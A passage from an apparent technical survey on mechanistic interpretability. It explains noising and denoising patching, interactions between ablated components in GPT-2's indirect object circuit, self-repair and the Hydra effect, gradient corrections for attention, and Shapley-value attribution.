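The noising effect is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 with t = 1, and the denoising effect is the same change with t = 0. If Ψ is smooth, their difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²g/∂s∂t over all values of s and t. By the chain rule, this derivative is δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, where H is the Hessian of Ψ, so

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average Hessian over all combinations of s and t. It follows that

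|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ in that region)

An interaction can therefore be large only if the component changes, its bypass changes, and the later layers are nonlinear between the four states. For Y = x1x2, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is the change in x1 times the change in x2. If both inputs fall from 1 to 0, the noising effect of x1 is 1, and all of it is interaction. If both fall from 1 to 1/2, the noising effect is 1/2, and half of it, 1/4, is interaction.

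OR and AND have sharp corners, so they need the four-run definition, but the usual operations in a transformer are smooth enough for the formula. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the formula on six heads of GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the curvature stays about the same.

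Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive a similar formula for two edges into the same component in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. They use the Hessian at the clean input alone, so their version is an approximation that holds only for small changes. They conclude that independent scores for edges cannot always capture which routes matter. They also trained a graph neural network, which lets connected parts of a graph exchange information, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. On 16 test cases, its median score was 0.946 with this exchange and 0.926 without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They note that interactions may not be the only reason for this small gain.

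### How often noising and denoising disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by their average noising effect and again by their average denoising effect. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from almost perfect to moderate:

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
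| Indirect object task, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing year ranges, year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object task, unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation was lower in larger models on the last two tasks, at 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for year ranges in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity between the clean and corrupted prompts. Similar prompts produce small changes in the component and its bypass, which limits the interaction. This may also explain why Vig and colleagues, who introduced this kind of analysis to language models in 2020, could assume no interaction. On one of their datasets, they changed only one pronoun and found that the two effects nearly matched. However, the size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move, and similar wording is an unreliable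 guide to that, since the corruption for year ranges changes only two digits.

A correlation over all heads also gives unimportant heads as much weight as important ones, so it may exaggerate how much the rankings disagree in practice. But on the indirect object task, the rankings also disagree about some of the best-known heads, as the next table shows.

Interactions are much rarer in the artificial networks that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. The compiled transformer stores each variable in its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with something else the corruption changed,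 for example by comparing two counts.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every pair of component and input. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Recovering circuits perfectly in such networks therefore hardly tests whether a method can handle interactions.

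### Interactions in the indirect object circuit

The heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small show what interactions look like in a network that nobody designed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 pairs of sentences, with unrelated names in the corrupted sentence. These are the average effects on the logit difference for some of the heads:

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
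|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

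Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by noising, because its negative interaction nearly cancels its denoising effect. Head 9.6, a name mover, ranks 2nd by denoising but 142nd by noising. Corrupting it raises the logit difference, presumably because later heads change their outputs in response. A researcher who used only noising, the more common choice, would therefore conclude that head 9.6 is one of the most harmful heads in the network.

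The heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite problem. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are among the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is among the top 26 by denoising, at 19th. These heads help steer the name movers' attention. In a corrupted sentence with unrelated names, neither "Mary" nor "John" appears, so steering attention there can hardly affect the difference between their logits.

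Making the prompts more similar would remove most of these interactions but would also hide some of the heads. With swapped names, noising places none of the four induction heads in the top 26, even though head 5.5 ranks second with unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring what individual components do, partly because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. They recommend a wide range of changes for confirming that a circuit is complete.

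The effects also vary a lot around their averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across sentence pairs is larger than the absolute value of its average.

### Ablating several components together

A second kind of interaction appears when researchers ablate several components at once. For two components A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

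cross-interaction = joint noising effect − noising effect of A − noising effect of B

For the test functions, with x1 and x2 as the two components, this gives:

- OR: 1 − 0 − 0 = +1
- AND: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1
- SUM: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

These signs are the opposite of those for the interaction between x1 and its bypass, which was −1 for OR and +1 for AND, because the two quantities are computed from the same four runs but with the subtractions in a different order. The cross-interaction is the noising effect of x1 with x2 corrupted, minus its noising effect with x2 clean. A positive value means that each component matters more when the other is corrupted.

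For larger groups, the joint effect equals the sum of the single noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. Measuring only pairs may not be enough. For example, min(1, x1 + x2 + x3) stays at 1 if any one input is clean, so all single effects and pairwise cross-interactions are zero, and the whole effect comes from the three-way cross-interaction. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more, which is too many to measure one by one.

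Even pairwise ablations can change how we interpret a network. On the task of completing year ranges, ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowers the metric by 0.374 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is +0.216, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, so separate scores understate how much the two MLPs matter together. Earlier researchers had described the first four MLPs mainly as a chain in which later ones rely on earlier ones. A chain would make the cross-interactions negative, as they are between the first MLP and each of the other three. The third MLP evidently also overlaps in function with the second and the fourth.

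Ablating components together with their known backups can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the three name mover heads and eight backup name mover heads together lowers the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). The effects of a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive, so ablating that many heads does not generally produce interactions this strong.

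There is less evidence from larger models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) finds non-negligible interactions between components in different layers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it tests only five cases. In all five, patching a group of components also had a different effect from setting the same components to zero, with differences between 0.224 and 0.852. The two operations use different replacement values and different starting inputs, so these differences do not measure interaction alone.

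Ablating the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was also smaller with all heads ablated on 860 of the 1,000 individual sentence pairs. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit has been ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so without the circuit they push the output towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

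This complicates the usual test of a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it. The test measures the effect of the outside heads while the circuit is working, but shows little about what those heads do without the circuit.

### What pairs of heads reveal

Cross-interactions can distinguish relationships between heads that look the same when each head gets a single score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. All were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's description of components in series as an AND gate, since an S-inhibition head matters less once the signal it uses is missing.

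The backup name movers do not all respond the same way when the name movers are ablated. The four that resemble the name movers have negative interactions with the rest of the network, but three of them have nearly the same noising effect whether or not the name movers are present. For those three, the negative interaction probably does not mean that they stand in for the name movers. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07 with the rest of the network, but its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful under the same ablation, with its effect going from −0.36 to +0.24.

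The S-inhibition heads also have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers. The two groups of heads do different jobs, so the positive sign doesn't suggest redundancy here, though it does for OR. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halves the harm the negative name movers do, so that harm depends on head 8.6.

In the function Y = 2A − AB, A and B are 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. A alone produces an output of 2, and B cancels half of it, so Y is 1 when both are clean. Corrupting A lowers Y by 1, corrupting B raises it by 1, and corrupting both lowers it by 1. The cross-interaction is the joint drop minus the two individual drops, or 1 − 1 + 1 = +1. This is the same value as for OR, although B cannot replace A and has no effect without it.

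### Sorting edges into AND, OR and additive

Researchers had already tried to use the difference between noising and denoising to work out how components combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run a circuit-finding algorithm once with noising and once with denoising, then sort the edges by which circuits contain them:

- AND edges are only in the noising circuit.
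- OR edges are only in the denoising circuit.
- Additive edges are in both.

This matches the effects of x1 in the test functions. It also shows why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be incomplete. To reproduce the behaviour, a circuit needs every AND edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. Removing a circuit destroys the behaviour only if the circuit includes every OR edge, every additive edge and at least one edge from each AND gate.

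Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and additive labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little, and removing two additive edges did considerably more than removing one. The sources of the edges were also consistent with the labels. Induction heads received AND edges from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads, which they need for different reasons, while S-inhibition heads received OR edges from several induction heads that do the same job.

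Chen and colleagues then built circuits using both kinds of intervention. Removing these circuits damaged the behaviour more than removing circuits of the same size built with noising alone, and repeated searches gave more consistent results. However, the new circuits were generally no better at reproducing the behaviour, and they describe the contribution as mainly theoretical.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the circuits and the method used to find them. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising one, some additive edges appear only in the larger circuit and are wrongly labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, which reduced these errors but is not guaranteed to eliminate them. They found nearly equal numbers of each type with ACDC but far fewer OR edges with edge attribution patching, so the proportions do not measure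 how much of a network is redundant.

The method is still in use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same sorting rule in *Navigating by Old Maps* to study how circuits move during fine-tuning in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results suggest that three labels are too few. They measured whole heads instead of edges, so they did not test the sorting directly, but applying the rule to their data gives at least one misleading label. Head 9.9 ranks in the top 26 by both noising and denoising, so the rule would label it additive, even though its interaction is almost eight times its noising effect.

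A single label also cannot describe a component that interacts differently with different partners. For example, head 8.6 has a cross-interaction of −0.503 with induction head 5.5 and +0.630 with negative name mover 10.7. In the function 2A − AB, the rule would label A additive and B an AND edge, but neither label shows that B reduces A's effect.

### Reporting interactions instead of removing them

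Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against removing the interaction and reporting only the denoising effect, because every way of avoiding interactions has a drawback. Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name, and using very similar prompts can hide these heads too. Controlling for every interaction would mean testing every combination of components.

One proposal is to report the interaction as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists do. In one study, alcohol was associated with more stomach infections in younger adults and fewer in older ones, so an average over both groups would have been misleading. Similarly, a large interaction in a network means that a component's score may not hold on other prompts or when other components change.

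Using both noising and denoising seems right, especially since it takes only two patched runs per component instead of one, or 288 runs for all the heads of GPT-2 small, plus the clean and corrupted runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also supports using both. It argues that a patching effect alone shows neither that a component is necessary nor that it is the only one that could produce the behaviour.

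Interpreting an interaction is harder than measuring it. In the indirect object circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues could compare their values with groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. In most networks, no one has identified such groups, and if functions are spread over many components, each interaction will mix several relationships. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that measuring interactions does not replace a search over combinations, but they expect it to help researchers choose which combinations to test.

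## Redundancy and self-repair

Ablating an important component can have little effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, most of the behaviour remained.

Such a result can have two causes. The components may be redundant, like x1 and x2 in OR, where neither input changes when the other is lost. Or the contributions of other components may change after the ablation and partly offset the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

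Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair through a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. If an ablation changes the direct effect by ΔDE and the logit by Δlogit, then

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

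This definition of self-repair also covers cases where no component detects damage or takes over the ablated component's job. In the small graph from the discussion of path patching, b = 2a and Y = 3a − b. Ablating A lowers a from 1 to 0, which removes a direct effect of 3 but lowers Y by only 1, so the self-repair is 2. This happens because B subtracts 2 from Y before the ablation and nothing after it.

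### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured the output's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

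For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. The researchers had expected at least that much damage, because ablation also deprives later layers of an input they may need.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after ablating a single attention layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLPs lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, which they call erasure, and lowered it less after the ablation.

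A toy model separates the two responses. Let y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u, and ablation sets x to 0. Two choices of f make the ablation harmless:

- Erasure: f = −x
- Replacement: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 1, erasure keeps y at 0 before and after the ablation, and replacement keeps it at 1.

In Chinchilla, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. The direct effect of the ablated layer best predicted the response at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response to that ablation came from MLPs erasing less, rather than from new heads taking over.

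Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla also shows self-repair but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward a network for tolerating the loss.

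Those experiments ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and also tested other models. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the lost direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but this had no clear correlation with the effect of ablation. An average such as "late heads are 70% repaired" could therefore be badly wrong for a particular prompt.

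### Suppression that weakens

Some self-repair comes from components that work against the prediction. McDougall and colleagues (2023) described copy suppression, in which a head of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting. When other heads stop promoting "Mary", this head has less to suppress, so the logit falls less than it otherwise would. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the backup behaviour in the indirect object task to copy suppression. The negative name movers fit this description, since ablating the name movers weakens their effect.

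Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in MLPs on any given prompt to a small set of neurons. These "erasure neurons" counteract an earlier head's output, and they counteract it less when that head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts could make each neuron look unimportant.

### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Self-repair can occur even when no later head or MLP responds. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length once the mean is removed. If an ablation changes this factor to S', then, leaving biases aside,

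Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · ΔDE

The first term is the change in what the rest of the network contributes. Components that promote the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the residual stream vector. S' is then smaller than S, so the normalisation amplifies everything that remains.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head had a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although the rescaling is only 2%.

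Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effects, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced its activations with those from other text, 99% when they used averages, and 100% when they used zeros. The head is in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP side by side, so only the normalisation comes after it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair overall.

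The share should depend on the metric. Rescaling also multiplies the logit difference, but that difference is usually much smaller than a single logit. With a logit difference of 3.56 and the same head and ratio as in the example, the first term is only 0.07, and the metric falls by 0.44. This kind of self-repair therefore affects attribution with the logit difference less than one might expect from the 30% figure.

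### Redistribution inside the softmax

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes a form of self-repair within a single attention head. Suppose the head's attention weights on three positions are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values there are [1, 1, 0], so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0, so the two scores combine like the inputs of an OR gate.

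The gradient vanishes as well. Let z be the output to be explained, a_j the attention score at position j, s_j the attention weight, and g_j = ∂z/∂s_j the effect of a small change in that weight. The derivatives of softmax are

∂s_j/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)

∂s_k/∂a_j = −s_k s_j, for k ≠ j

By the chain rule,

∂z/∂a_j = s_j [(1 − s_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_k g_k]

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − s_j is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

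∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

Every term contains a weight and a difference between the values of g at two positions. In the example, g is [1, 1, 0]. The gradient for the first position is zero because the second and third positions contribute nothing to it: g_1 − g_2 = 0, and the third position's weight is 0. However, the gradient with respect to the weight s_1 is 1.

The gradient vanishes because raising one position's score adds exactly as much attention to that position as it removes from the other. The cause is not saturation, as in a head that puts 0.99 of its attention on one word, because an attention weight is most sensitive to its own score when the weight is 1/2.

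Real attention weights are never exactly zero, and two words rarely have identical values. Edin and colleagues prove that if g is the same at every position with a weight above some small ε, then for each of those positions

|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε s_j Σ_k |g_j − g_k|

where the sum runs over the positions with weights of at most ε. Components that feed the head's queries and keys can then get scores close to zero, even if they jointly determine where the head attends. The softmax repair of Kramár and colleagues wouldn't help with a single key here. It recomputes the effect of changing one score exactly, and that effect really is zero.

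### Changing the backward pass

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes backpropagation in three places. (It also had the best average score on one measure in a benchmark of circuit-finding methods.)

The first change divides the attention scores by a higher temperature T and recomputes the softmax before taking its derivatives. This flattens the weights. With T = 2, weights of [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] become about [0.454, 0.454, 0.092]. If g is again [1, 1, 0], the formula for the first position gives 0.042 instead of 0.010, leaving aside a constant factor of 1/T. The result is larger because the third position, where g is different, now has more weight. Edin and colleagues found this method empirically and chose T = 2 from tests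 on one model and two datasets, so the exact size of such a score has no strict causal meaning.

The second change treats the scale of each layer normalisation as a constant. This excludes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda measured.

The third change in GIM is to divide the gradient by 2 where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where an MLP multiplies its input by a gate. Suppose an input X = 3 produces a query Q = 4X = 12 and a key K = 5X = 15. Their product is 180, so setting X to 0 changes it by 180. The gradient of the product with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the change in X gives an estimate of 360. This estimate counts the change once through Q with K intact and once through K with Q intact, which is the same double counting seen with AND. Dividing the gradient by 2 gives 180.

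Halving is correct here only because X affects both factors and falls to zero. If X fell to 1 instead, the true change would be 160 and the halved estimate 120. If a component affected only Q, ordinary backpropagation would be correct, and halving would remove half of the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for single components, although it improved their results.

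They tested the softmax change against joint ablation. They took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most and selected cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They then removed the two largest attention scores, separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the modified gradient matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

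This is good evidence that redistribution happens, but the cases were selected for the conditions under which the theory predicts it. The softmax change also contributed less than the other two changes in most tests of input attribution. On a set of yes-or-no questions, for example, GIM's comprehensiveness for a LLaMA model with one billion parameters was 0.69. It was 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the correction for products, and 0.36 without the frozen normalisation.

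Whether to measure a joint effect depends on the question. An explanation of an earlier component should include the joint effect of both attention scores if the component affects both, but if it affects only one, the individual effect of zero is correct. GIM always assumes that all the interacting scores change, which Edin and colleagues call a naive assumption.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation already oppose the signal in the intact network. On their account, an ablation only reduces the signal these components oppose, so nothing responds to the damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests otherwise.

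A complete removal can't test this claim, because it would produce the same result if a component switched on after the damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore change the signal by degrees. They pair each prompt x with a partner x' that has the opposite answer. If a neuron's activation is a(x) on one and a(x') on the other, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the average of the two activations and Δ = a(x') − a(x). The clean activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's activation −1.

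The neuron in an earlier example outputs 12 on sentences that repeat a name and 10 on other sentences, so m = 11 and Δ = −2. Replacing 12 with zero gives a dose of 2 × 11/(−2) = −11, far beyond a full reversal. The dose also differs from pair to pair, so a researcher who sets a neuron to zero gives each prompt a different dose without choosing it. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but not all of it if the couplings themselves vary.

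Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether factual statements were true or false. They first identified one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to various doses and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose. To do so, they replaced that unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, after dosing the core there too. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution of a unit r approximately followed a line:

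E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A unit with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. B in the small graph follows this law exactly. Its value is 1 + λ on the clean input and 1 − λ on the partner. The network subtracts B, so its contribution is −2λ. Although the graph is linear and fixed, B opposes the output by 2 in the clean state (λ = 1), has no effect at the midpoint (λ = 0), and supports the output by 2 at a full reversal (λ = −1).

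Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 1/2 and −1/2. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65 and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A unit's slope tended to be steeper when the weights it uses to read the residual stream aligned more closely with the core's output, which fits a coupling built into the network better than a special response to damage.

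The account has several limits, most of which Ahmad and colleagues state themselves:

- They tested one task at one token position and don't know whether the law extends to tasks in which a model writes longer text.
- They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 says nothing about the network as a whole.
- Beyond a full reversal, the responses level off.
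- The intermediate doses show that the response is smooth but don't exclude some other smooth curve.
- In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose had more effect than the sum of the separate changes, which two independent linear couplings would not produce.

### Counterweights or dormant backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by contrast, describes backups that are dormant in the intact model and become important only once the primary components are removed. The replacement rule in McGrath and colleagues' toy model works this way, while copy suppression and erasure are closer to counterweights.

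The two accounts predict different responses to partial damage. If x falls from 1 to 1/2 in the toy model, the erasure term moves halfway, from −1 to −1/2. The replacement term jumps from 0 to 1, although a realistic backup would presumably have a less abrupt threshold. The responses Ahmad and colleagues measured at intermediate doses look much more like erasure.

A counterweight can also look dormant. If own_r = 2 and γ_r = −2, the unit contributes 0 in the clean state and 2 when the dose is 0. An ordinary ablation would seem to activate it, even though its contribution changes linearly with the dose. Finding that a component has no effect in the intact network is therefore not enough to show that it is dormant.

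The indirect object task provides some support for both. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach follow the linear law there, and all seven are counterweights. Head 11.2, a backup name mover, could also be a counterweight, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a shift from harmful to helpful. Head 10.2, another backup name mover, mattered little until they ablated the name movers. It looks more like a dormant backup, but this can't be confirmed without testing intermediate doses.

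The evidence doesn't support a single explanation for self-repair. If every later component responded linearly, with the same coefficients on every prompt, name mover 9.9 would have the same noising and denoising effects, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two differ greatly. Redistribution inside a softmax doesn't follow a fixed coefficient either. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by layer normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because swapping one natural activation for another need not shorten the residual stream as removal does.

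The dispute matters for attribution because it changes what a small ablation effect means. If a counterweight cancels two thirds of a head's direct effect, the remaining third is the head's total effect in the intact network, and the direct effect overstates it. If a dormant backup becomes active when the head is ablated, the effect is small because of a component that played no part in the original output. The head produced that output, so the ablation understates its contribution.

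### Redundancy among three features

Ablating larger groups can show whether overlap extends beyond pairs. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested this in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that takes the activity of genes in a cell as its input instead of words. The experiment set features from sparse autoencoders to zero, alone and in combination, and measured the change d in features at layer 17. For three features,

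ratio = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

A ratio of 1 means the sizes of the effects add. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 measured triplet effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only 0.14% were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as groups get larger, and that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once.

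The test functions suggest that the ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets reflect features that depend on one another rather than back each other up. Resetting either input of AND removes the whole output, and so does resetting both, which gives a ratio of 1/2. With three necessary inputs, the ratio is 1/3. Resetting one input of OR does nothing, while resetting both removes everything, so true backups would push the ratio above 1. The fall from pairs to triplets therefore doesn't require deeper redundancy. Each triplet took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some of them may form a chain. There were only eight triplets, all from one model.

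### A search for a backup circuit

Self-repair doesn't always happen. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to continue phrases such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or event. The researchers measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for inanimate nouns.

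Punzo and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find a circuit in each model that restored at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted metrics. They then removed the circuit's edges and ran the same search on what was left. In every model, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they removed only the 20 highest-scoring edges, the new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

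These results are evidence against a compact backup, but Punzo and colleagues note that the results don't rule out redundancy spread over many edges or a backup that a different search would find. The removed connection from the input to the first MLP, which had one of the highest scores, may also be a bottleneck. A backup in later layers that needs the same information would fail without it. Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small leaves the earlier parts of its circuit intact, so a closer comparison would remove only the late components of the animacy circuit and leave their inputs in place.

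## Measuring groups of components together

A researcher can detect redundancy only by ablating several components at once, but there are far too many groups to try them all. A network with n components has 2^n subsets, or about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Practical methods test a tiny fraction of these, so what they can find depends on which subsets they test and the assumptions they use for the rest.

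### Shapley values

The Shapley value, game theory's method for dividing credit, works for components as well as inputs. Let v(S) be the metric when the components in the set S are clean and all others are corrupted. Start with everything corrupted, switch the components to clean one at a time in a random order, and record how much each switch changes the metric. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all orders:

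φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out component i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S, so every size gets equal weight. The values add up to the total effect, interchangeable components get equal values, and a component that never changes the metric gets zero.

With two components there are only two orders:

| | OR | AND | SUM |
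|---|---|---|---|
| Change when x1 is first | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Change when x1 is second | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first row is the denoising effect of x1 and the second is its noising effect. The Shapley value averages these two effects, which gives each component half of the interaction and hides whether the interaction is positive or negative. As with integrated gradients, we therefore cannot use it to distinguish redundant components from jointly necessary ones.

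Researchers can calculate effects exactly when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats a head's queries, keys and values as three players, each either clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations to test. With more components, researchers have to sample the combinations.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for 17,216 filters, the units of a convolutional network, in the image classifier Inception-v3. They used overall accuracy as the metric and ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average. Sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate, but each order needs thousands of runs, so they took two shortcuts. They stopped following an order once the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and counted the remaining changes as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100.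 Each shortcut reduced the computation roughly tenfold.

Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered the accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters didn't change the accuracy. Shapley values evidently identify filters that matter together, but they don't show how those filters combine. Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair of neurons that improves performance when both are present or both are absent, and harms it when only one is present. Suppose the metric is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Switching on a neuron first changes the metric by −1 and switching it on second changes it by +1, so both neurons get a Shapley value of 0, the same as neurons that do nothing.

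### Interaction indices

A pairwise interaction index measures whether two components contribute more or less together than separately. In a given context S, the interaction between i and j is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

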